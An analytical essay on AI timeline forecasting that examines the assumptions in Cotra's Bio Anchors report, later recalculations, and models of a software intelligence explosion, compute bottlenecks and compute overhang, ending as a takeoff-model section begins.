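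In two of the epidemic studies that varied all inputs together, the inputs that mattered most described what people would do. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* compared four ways of lifting restrictions and found that most of the uncertainty came from features of the strategies, such as how many people would take part, rather than from biological factors, such as how long patients stay infectious. In Sumner and White's model, about 40 percent of the variance in the ten-year fall in tuberculosis came from the share of people who return for their skin test result.

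## Bio Anchors: a cautious rate and a date that came out too late

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) spread its estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI) over more than 20 orders of magnitude (OOMs), but used fixed values for the rates that determine when developers could afford that compute. Many critics attacked the wide estimate, which rests on analogies with brains and evolution. The clearest error was in one of the fixed rates, the pace of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had deliberately set below the measured pace.

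### From brains to a date

Cotra began by estimating how much compute a developer would have needed to train TAI with the methods of 2020. Three of the six guesses, or anchors, imagine a neural network about as powerful as a human brain, and use the formula

training compute = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per attempt × number of attempts.

Cotra put the first factor at about 10¹⁶. Larger networks need more attempts. The middle factor, the *effective horizon length*, is how long the AI must act before it can learn whether it did well. An AI that predicts the next word of a text finds out at once, while one learning to run a company might have to wait for months. Training with a horizon of one day instead of one second takes 86,400 times as much compute, or almost 5 OOMs more. Cotra called this factor the biggest source of uncertainty.

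The other three anchors use the computation in a human childhood, the size of the human genome, and the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution. As Epoch AI explains, the weights on the six anchors sum to 90 percent, and the remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

| Anchor | Weight | Typical FLOP needed in 2020 | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall by 2100 |
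| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (seconds or minutes) | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (hours or days) | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (months or years) | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
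| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The last two columns describe algorithmic progress, which lowers each requirement at a fixed rate until it reaches a fixed limit.

In Cotra's central forecast, developers can afford larger training runs over time because budgets grow and computation gets cheaper. The largest run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the budget doubles every two years. Davidson notes that budget growth slows to 3 percent a year after reaching about $200 billion. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. The model's probability of TAI by a given year is roughly the probability that TAI requires no more compute than developers can afford by then. According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that probability was 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

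The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight. Its typical requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, falls 1,000-fold to 3 × 10³¹ by 2040, and then stays there. A developer can afford about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10³¹ in about 2046, which is when the requirement is met. The table repeats this calculation with other assumptions about algorithmic progress. In each case, progress continues at its full rate until it reaches the limit.

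| Algorithmic progress | Limit | Year in which the run becomes affordable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement halves every 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2046 |
| Requirement halves every 16 months | 1,000-fold | 2046 |
| Requirement halves every 16 months | None | 2039 |
| Requirement falls threefold every year | None | 2032 |

With the limit in place, a faster rate doesn't change this anchor's date. The requirement reaches its floor in 2033 instead of 2040, but developers still have to wait until 2046 for enough hardware. The limit also made the forecast later, though discussions of the model's error usually concentrate on the rate. At a threefold improvement every year, developers would reach all the improvement the model allows for the century in a little over six years.

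### How Cotra chose the rate

The main evidence on algorithmic progress came from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The study measured how much compute later networks needed to match the performance of AlexNet, which had made a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. Hernandez and Brown retrained the six leading designs from 2012 to 2019 and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's performance. The best design of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved roughly every 16 months.

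Cotra had two other sources. In one, the running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years. The other, an older survey of six fields, implied halving times of 13 to 36 months, as Cotra's adviser Paul Christiano summarised it.

Cotra then slowed these rates, for reasons quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Researchers can directly optimise performance on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but nobody can yet do so on a transformative task, because nobody has trained an AI that can perform one. Such a task might also require progress on several skills, such as vision, language and motor control. Cotra admitted to having done "very little research" on algorithmic trends, and expected many readers to want to change the numbers, some in the opposite direction.

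These are arguments about the true rate, so Cotra was not simply adding a safety margin. The word "conservative" comes from Davidson, whose 2023 model follows Bio Anchors in assuming that algorithms for training AGI improve more slowly than measurements in specific fields suggest, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years. (The weighted average of Cotra's own halving times is about 2.4 years.) Most of the measurements gave doubling times of one to two years. Davidson adds that a faster rate would bring AGI 2 to 5 years sooner and speed up takeoff.

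So the slow rate was conservative only in that it made a modest claim, below the past trend. It gave no safety margin to anyone worried about having too little time.

### What happened to the inputs

The 2050s are still a long way off, so the evidence that Cotra's date is too late comes mainly from the inputs to her forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Crossing 12 OOMs takes about 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 years at the observed rate.

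Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the length of training runs, which developers also increased. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, which happens to equal the growth they had expected from physical compute and algorithms combined. Algorithms improved threefold a year, against an expected 1.3-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, that algorithmic gap accounts for about three quarters of the total shortfall.

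Cotra's deliberate caution explains only part of the gap between the expected and observed rates of algorithmic progress. A halving time of 16 months means a 1.7-fold improvement every year, and one of 2.5 years means 1.3-fold. Using the 16-month figure unchanged would have closed about 30 percent of the gap. The rest was already present in the 16-month measurement.

Cotra's report did well in other respects. Astral Codex Ten credits it with predicting that AI would keep improving mainly through more compute, when many people doubted this. Cotra also moved the median forecast to 2040 in 2022. But the original model gave less than a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving by the date that was the median forecast in early 2026.

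### What researchers hold fixed when they measure progress

To measure algorithmic progress, a researcher has to hold another variable fixed. Hernandez and Brown fixed performance at the level AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019 this was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the large savings in compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, later work found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Frontier AI developers work on hard tasks, so the AlexNet benchmark understated their progress. Cotra had worried about the opposite error, that a narrow benchmark would exaggerate progress on a transformative task.

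The amount of compute matters too. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They removed important innovations from small models, one at a time, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

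Much of the difference came from replacing an older kind of network with the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Once Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 100 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher with the budget for only the small run will measure a tenfold gain, while a frontier developer doing the large run will get a 100-fold gain from the same method. A developer who moves from the small run to the large one will also seem to have made algorithmic progress, although nobody has invented anything in between.

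On this evidence, Cotra's rate was not far off for small models. A gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years is at most 1.5-fold a year, and Cotra and Davidson assumed 1.3-fold. But forecasting TAI requires the rate for the largest training runs.

Parker Whitfill (2025) raises a different problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Studies like that of Ho and colleagues compare the performance, compute and dates of models that developers happened to train, rather than running experiments. But developers choose how much compute to use, and they may choose differently when they have a better algorithm. If a company spends the most compute on its best new method, a statistician who can't see the quality of the method will credit some of its effect to the compute. If the company instead uses a good method to save money, the statistician will give compute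 too little credit. The threefold figure is therefore uncertain, although the estimate of 2- to 6-fold in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lies entirely above Cotra's rate.

### John Crox's recalculation

John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model gives some idea of how far better inputs would have moved the date. The model has the same basic structure as Bio Anchors but also lets AI speed up AI research. Davidson's published simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive work. Crox started from the model's interactive version, which gave 2040 for automating the whole economy.

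Astral Codex Ten says that Crox used Epoch AI's figures for recent trends and got 2030, but Crox also made one other change.

| What Crox changed | Full automation |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2040 |
| Growth of compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Estimate of how much AI research existing AI could automate | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The other change lowered the estimated compute needed for full automation. Davidson's central estimate for AGI, based on the Bio Anchors distribution, was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. Crox replaced it with an estimate that starts from existing AI. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Using Davidson's model of how much more effective compute it takes to get from a small percentage to 100 percent, full automation needs only about 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost 4 OOMs less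 than Davidson's estimate.

The 2.5 percent figure is much harder to verify than the growth rates. Crox supported it with tests of AI on research tasks and interviews with researchers. But he considered anything from 1 to 10 percent reasonable and admitted the figure was hard to ground in data. He attributed about half of the total change in the date to the new growth rates.

The two changes save about 5 and 8 years separately but only about 11 together, because removing an order of magnitude saves less time when growth is faster.

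Crox's headline date of 2030 is an average of three scenarios. The central one reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the "conservative" one in 2035. The conservative scenario assumes that 2024 systems could automate only 1 percent of research, that the remaining distance is longer, and that growth slows sharply. Including it makes the average two years later than the central scenario.

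Crox compares expected growth of 2.5-fold a year with observed growth of 12-fold, while Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold. The observed rates are close, and either would cover 12 OOMs in 11 or 12 years. The difference between the expected rates matters more, because 12 OOMs take 30 years at 2.5-fold and 22 years at 3.6-fold. Progress in OOMs was 2.7 times as fast as expected by Crox's numbers and not quite twice as fast by the blog's. No single yearly rate describes the old forecast well, since growth in Davidson's original settings slows after about 2029.

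Astral Codex Ten concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". Algorithmic progress was the largest error in the growth rates, but Crox's table doesn't support blaming it for the whole difference between 2040 and 2030, because correcting all the growth rates together only moves the date to late 2034.

### What critics saw at the time

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law would continue. If computers keep getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford almost any training run, so the details about brains and evolution add little to the result. He also noted in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was wrong about Moore's Law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two weakly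 supported numbers.

Hobbhahn, who objected to the fixed rates, also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he also gives a reason to expect TAI's effects later. The model estimates when someone could train such an AI, and he guesses that building it and putting it to use could take up to four more years.

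Another critic agreed about the fixed rates but wanted a forecast that was both wider and later. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra was too optimistic about hardware, because prices had recently halved only every 3.5 years or so, not every 2.5. A reader replied that uncertainty about the rates raises the chance of a very early date as well as a very late one, so the criticism should make people take TAI by 2030 more seriously.

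So informed people disagreed about the direction of the error. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if Cotra had used distributions for the rates, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how important they were and left more room for an early date. That seems right about their importance, but the evidence available would have limited how wide the distributions were. Cotra's sources gave halving times from 13 to 36 months, while the observed rate, a threefold improvement every year, is a halving time of less than 8 months. Spreading the probability evenly over the published measurements would have given the observed rate no chance.

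### A bound or a best guess

Karnofsky defended the model as better at bounding the date of TAI than at pinpointing it. He didn't expect anyone to build TAI by the brute-force training that Cotra describes. But he would be at least mildly surprised if TAI hadn't arrived by 2060, because by then developers could afford enormous training runs and would have had 40 years to solve other problems.

Cotra had similarly argued that the model estimates when one expensive route becomes affordable, and that someone might find a cheaper one first. Karnofsky calls the median date "a soft upper bound" for this reason in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, an answer to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky objected that the expensive route might not work at all, since current designs might stop improving long before they reached human level. In that case, knowing when the route becomes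 affordable would not help us predict when TAI will come.

Yet Cotra chose to treat the result as a "rough central estimate", neither particularly conservative nor particularly aggressive. TAI will probably arrive before a useful upper bound, but it has only an even chance of arriving before the median. An upper bound can therefore serve as a median only if other errors roughly offset its bias toward a late date.

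Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the expensive route is affordable by 2052. Even then, developers might lack the right data or run into regulation, so say that the route succeeds in time in only four cases out of five. That lowers the chance of TAI by 2052 to 40 percent. If there is also an independent 1 in 6 chance that someone finds a cheaper route by then, the total is

1 − 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5,

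and 2052 is the median after all. But if the chance of a cheaper route is 1 in 3, the total rises to 60 percent and the median comes earlier.

Cotra believed that the errors roughly offset each other, and gave a sensible account of when. Around 2025, the model would overestimate the chance of TAI, because developers who could afford the compute would still need time to gather data and test their systems. By around 2075, someone would probably have found another way to build TAI, so the model would underestimate its chance. The two errors would cancel somewhere in between, plausibly around 2050. But Cotra admitted to "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" that a more principled analysis would handle separately.

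Assuming slow algorithmic progress is appropriate for an upper bound on the date, but in a median estimate it is an error unless the forecaster expects progress to be slow.

Cotra's central forecast mixed conservative assumptions with a less conservative one. Cotra described the long-horizon anchor as one that "errs conservative", and made the "somewhat conservative" assumption that if TAI needs more compute than the evolution anchor predicts, nobody will build it this century. But Cotra also assumed that hardware prices would fall faster than the recent trend, which makes the forecast less reliable as an upper bound on TAI's arrival date. Over 40 years, a price that halves every 2.5 years falls about 65,000-fold, while one that halves every 3.5 years falls less than 3,000-fold. At the slower rate, the same money would buy only about a twenty-fourth as much compute. Anyone who wanted a bound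 could have started from the separate conservative and aggressive forecasts that Cotra published alongside the best guess.

### The burden of proof

Karnofsky made the forecast more conservative again when he turned it into probabilities. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says that he, and to a lesser extent Cotra, tends to adjust "in a conservative direction" for general burden-of-proof reasons, instead of adopting the date that seems most reasonable on the report's evidence alone.

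One such adjustment lowered his probability of TAI by 2060. He normally gives 60 to 65 percent to something when he would be mildly surprised if it didn't happen, but he gave this 50 percent because he thought that people who make such a dramatic claim carry a significant burden of proof. He also put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 10 percent or more. If the unadjusted probability rises in a straight line from 10 percent in 2036 to 60 or 65 percent in 2060, it reaches 50 percent between 2053 and 2055, so the adjustment delays the median by five to seven years.

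People can reasonably demand strong evidence for a claim that the world is about to change completely. Such predictions have often been wrong, and a forecaster who treats that record as evidence should lower the probability. But a burden of proof is normally a rule for making decisions. A juror who thinks a defendant is 60 percent likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, without pretending that the chance is 40 percent. If the juror reports 40 percent to a parole board, the board may add its own benefit of the doubt and count the same caution twice.

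Something similar can happen when one forecaster builds on another. Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than had been measured, and Davidson adopted a similarly slow rate three years later. Cotra also kept the evolution anchor high despite seeing fairly simple ways to improve on evolution, partly as "an easy fudge" to account for computation the estimate might have missed. Karnofsky then lowered the probabilities for burden-of-proof reasons. Each disclosed their choices, but a reader who sees only the median of 2060 can't tell that they were made.

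## Holding compute fixed

Bio Anchors let compute grow and held the rate of algorithmic progress at a cautious value. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model built on Bio Anchors, has since made the opposite simplification: the stock of chips stays fixed and only the software improves. He asks whether AI that takes over AI research could keep accelerating progress without more computing power.

Daniel Eth and Davidson call this a *software intelligence explosion* in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). "Software" here means everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. Eth and Davidson assume no new chips at all, in response to sceptics, who often argue that better chips take too long to design and manufacture for AI progress to become explosive. They use fixed compute as an a fortiori assumption,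 noting that hardware will probably keep growing, which makes an explosion more likely than their analysis implies.

In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the available chips can run only one copy of it. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. Later improvements are harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months if physical limits didn't stop it first.

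The *return to software research*, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

### The growth equation

Real AI research also needs experiments, which run on chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use an equation that includes them. Leaving out constants, it is

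growth rate of A = (L^α × K^(1−α))^λ / A^β.

A is the level of software, L is research labour (human or AI) and K is the compute available for experiments. The exponent α is the weight of labour in research. A λ below 1 means researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to A, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. If K is constant, the growth rate then varies with A^(λα−β), so progress accelerates if

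r = λα/β > 1.

Davidson and Houlden's median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give an r of 1.2. Each doubling then takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. Much of the speed in their simulation comes from their assumption that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

They estimate a 60 percent chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of total AI progress, at recent rates, into one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, achieving three years of total progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software improvements. They call the lack of compute growth "obviously a conservative assumption".

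In the equation, more compute always means faster progress. At the median values, experimental compute (K) has an exponent of 0.3, so quadrupling it would make software progress about 50 percent faster at any given level of software. Holding compute fixed therefore makes it harder to conclude that three years of progress will probably fit into one.

But Davidson and Houlden also conclude that ten years of AI progress in one year is unlikely, and that thirty won't happen without a major paradigm shift. Holding compute fixed makes this conclusion easier to reach, so the assumption isn't conservative when the conclusion is used as reassurance.

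### Returns measured while compute was growing

The other difficulty is that nobody has been able to measure r with compute held fixed, because AI developers' compute has grown rapidly throughout the period the data cover. When the number of researchers doubled, they also got many more chips. A statistician who counts only the researchers will credit them with what the chips contributed.

The equation shows how large the error is. If experimental compute grew x times as fast as the number of researchers, measured in OOMs per year, then

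r with compute frozen = measured r × α / (α + (1 − α)x).

Davidson and Houlden don't use this formula, but they do adjust r for the freeze. The table follows their estimate from start to finish.

| Reason for the adjustment | r |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point: Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training, for example with better prompting | 4 |
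| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, each with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The two adjustments for fixed compute remove more than half of r. Eth and Davidson likewise lower their range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. A modeller who held K fixed but kept an r of 4 would get an explosion driven partly by chips that don't exist in the model.

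The adjustments may be too small. With α at 0.5, cutting r from 4 to 3 is right if experimental compute grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a small cut because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the leading training runs, and developers can't run more of those than before. But if all experimental compute counts, and it grew as fast as the number of researchers, r should fall from 4 to 2. The remaining steps would then bring r to about 0.8, and progress would slow.

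Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made a larger correction in a November 2025 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. In a competitive market, the share of spending that goes to an input indicates how much output depends on it. Ho and Whitfill estimate, mainly from OpenAI's 2024 budget, that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending at leading developers. Labour then has a weight of one third, so holding compute fixed cuts the return r to about a third of its value. Their central estimates of r for three fields of AI fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

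*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimates without the cut. It calculates that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. It treats compute as a separate obstacle and finds the evidence for it mixed. But if Ho and Whitfill are right about compute's weight, compute can't be treated separately, because it determines whether r is above 1.

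The next table shows how much this matters. It uses Davidson and Houlden's median values for everything except r, so software doubles in 11 days at first, and it leaves out the eventual limits.

| r | Time for software to improve tenfold | Time to improve 100,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 5 weeks | 5 months |
| 1.0 | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| 0.6 | 6 weeks | Almost 2 years |
| 0.4 | 8 weeks | 15 years |

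The value of r greatly affects the later stages but has very little effect on the first tenfold improvement, which depends mostly on the initial speed-up. Eth and Davidson similarly point out that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They think this may be roughly as fast as the best AI improves today with the help of more chips. A government could therefore have a very hard year even if a forecast of no explosion is correct.

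Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how close AI progress is to accelerating without growth in other inputs. They find that for this to happen, each extra point on a capability index from Epoch AI would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The gain per point has been around 9 percent since developers launched coding agents, although it has been rising.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

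Davidson and Houlden's equation assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing experiments, though each further missing experiment takes more labour to replace. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. It is the percentage by which firms increase their ratio of compute to labour when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. When σ is zero, firms need the two in fixed proportions. When it is below 1, compute and labour are *complements*, and whichever is scarce puts a ceiling on output. When it is above 1 they are *substitutes*, and unlimited growth in one is enough for unlimited output. The equation sets σ to exactly 1, the boundary between complements and substitutes.

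Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for an explosion in each case. In the notation used above, with compute frozen, the conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | λα > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

A negative β would mean each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So an explosion on fixed hardware more or less requires σ to be at least 1.

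One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies still shifted spending from labour to compute. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labour would be perfect complements.

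The answer therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. The data can't settle this because the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant for the whole decade, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, but they consider the question open.

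In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies to the bottleneck argument that even if compute and labour are complements, the ceiling on the speed of software progress might be high. The table shows how fast progress could become with unlimited AI researchers and today's compute, if both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress |
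| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

Estimates from other parts of the economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100, with one for American manufacturing implying about 6. Davidson finds anything below 10 implausible and has doubts about anything below 30. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop them as soon as the result was clear, while a washing machine factory has few comparable opportunities. His view is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could reasonably accept a lower ceiling.

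Davidson also concedes that an elasticity of exactly 1, which his report with Eth assumed, is probably a bit too high. Their model combines an assumption that works against an explosion with one that favours it, so the model as a whole is not necessarily conservative even if the first assumption is. He puts the chance of gaining at least 5 orders of magnitude of effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10 to 40 percent.

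He also replies that research depends on the number of experiments, not the number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. In the equation, K is then multiplied by A, just as L is. Because both inputs grow together, σ no longer matters, the threefold cut disappears, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β.

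However, anyone who makes this change also has to make it when estimating the return from past data, because experiments that need less compute would have been helping researchers then too. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. With those figures, counting the drop in compute per experiment raises the return with frozen compute from about 0.3 to about 0.6, which is still below 1.

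The reply also fails if experiments have to keep up with the frontier. Developers use better algorithms to make their leading models more capable, so an experiment on a model of comparable capability takes as much compute as before. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. That is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against one of 0.8, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and could have partly made up for the decline in experiments.

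Some newer models avoid the problem by leaving experiments out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) holds compute effectively constant and assumes that all the compute devoted to self-improvement runs AI researchers, which gives the easier condition that λ exceeds β. It calls the model "something of a lower bound", because AI could become more intelligent as well as more efficient. Omitting intelligence gains does make the model too slow, but omitting experiments could make it too fast, so the result isn't a true lower bound. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also leaves out experimental compute, but warns that it could be a bottleneck.

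There may also be a limit on how much research can happen at once. A company that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this doesn't hold for research. Two teams might make the same discovery, and the second copy is mostly worthless. More chips would not necessarily solve that problem.

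### When compute grows more slowly

Compute growth is more likely to slow than to stop. Whitfill and colleagues forecast how a slowdown would affect AI's *time horizon*, the length of tasks that an AI completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their model goes to the opposite extreme from Forethought's. It assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, human or AI, has no effect. In the long run,

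growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute.

If compute growth halves, so do algorithmic progress and the growth rate of the time horizon. The note says this rules out a software-only explosion.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used the same methods but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a fairly steady rate, which was similar in both families. This supports their assumption about what compute does for a given algorithm, but it doesn't rule out that more researchers could find better algorithms.

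They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
| --- | --- |
| One-week tasks, half completed | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, half completed | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80 percent completed | 7 years |

Harder milestones face longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. The note finds weak evidence that extra compute brings diminishing returns, which would lengthen the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. It therefore calls its main results a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if they increase.

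Both bounds hold only if labour can't replace compute. When the note includes human researchers in its calculation, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, but Ho and Whitfill estimated that weight for compute, and correcting this brings the result closer to 50 percent. However, the calculation covers only human researchers, whose numbers grow by 60 percent a year. If millions of AI researchers suddenly arrived, the delays could be considerably shorter, so anyone preparing for advanced AI shouldn't count on the extra years.

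In the earlier 8-OOM example, AGI was 20 years away under a complete compute freeze if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. If only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, the wait would be about 430 years with Davidson and Houlden's β of 0.25. If AI takes over the research early on and r stays above 1, the wait would be less than 20 years.

### Compute overhang

A government that wanted to delay AGI might limit the size of training runs without limiting chip production. Critics of such limits warn of a *compute overhang*, a stock of chips that developers could use for a much larger training run as soon as the limit ended. They argue that a limit might delay AGI but make the eventual jump larger and more sudden.

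Suppose AGI requires 8 OOMs more effective compute than today's largest training run, and a government caps runs at today's size for ten years. Algorithmic progress still adds 0.4 OOMs a year, and the available hardware grows by 0.6 OOMs a year. After ten years, the largest permitted run has gained 4 OOMs of effective compute, and the hardware for another 6 is available. If the government then lifts the cap, developers can go from 4 OOMs to 10 in a single training run, passing the AGI threshold. Without the cap, AGI would have arrived after eight years, and the last 4 OOMs would have taken four years. The cap has delayed AGI by about two years, but people lose the chance to see and adapt to the systems in between.

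The argument depends on chips continuing to accumulate. If companies stopped increasing their spending because they couldn't train larger models, only cheaper computation would add to the overhang, at 0.17 OOMs a year, or 1.7 OOMs after ten years. Lifting the cap would then bring the total to 5.7 OOMs, well short of AGI. But companies also need chips to run AI for their customers, and if that business kept growing under the cap, they might buy almost as many chips as before.

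The cap could also slow algorithmic progress, if researchers need large runs to find out what works. If algorithms improved by 0.2 OOMs a year instead of 0.4, the total after ten years, with the smaller overhang, would be only 3.7 OOMs. But developers could use the idle chips for many small experiments, and if those are informative, algorithms might improve faster with the cap than without it. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on the same question of substitution.

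Another objection is that a government could lift a cap gradually. If it raised the permitted size by one OOM a year after the tenth year, the remaining 4 OOMs would take almost three years. Developers would probably need some time anyway, since a run a million times larger than any before it would raise new engineering problems and need far more data. But a gradual schedule doesn't help if the cap ends because a company secretly breaks it or a rival country ignores it.

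People also disagree about the value of the time gained. Ten years could give researchers time to find better ways to control AI and governments time to write rules. Opponents of a cap reply that researchers learn most about the risks from the most capable models, which a cap would keep them from building. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the safety work researchers can do on weaker models.

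Limiting the chips themselves would avoid a hardware overhang, but better software could still cause a jump in capabilities. Eth and Davidson consider a case where governments stop all hardware growth just as AI becomes able to automate AI research. Even without an intelligence explosion, they think AI might keep improving at about today's pace for another year or so, starting from systems that can already do the work of AI researchers. They advise anyone planning a pause at that point to allow for this progress.

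## Takeoff models: a later date can mean a faster change

A cap on training runs could make AGI arrive later and more suddenly. The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind Davidson's 2023 report, can produce the same combination without government intervention. Some inputs that delay AGI also shorten takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. A forecaster who picks such an input to be cautious about the date therefore also forecasts a faster takeoff.

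The study's full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, explains why speed matters separately from the date. In a fast takeoff, people would have less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and whoever was ahead would be more likely to gain a decisive advantage.

### How the Full Takeoff Model works

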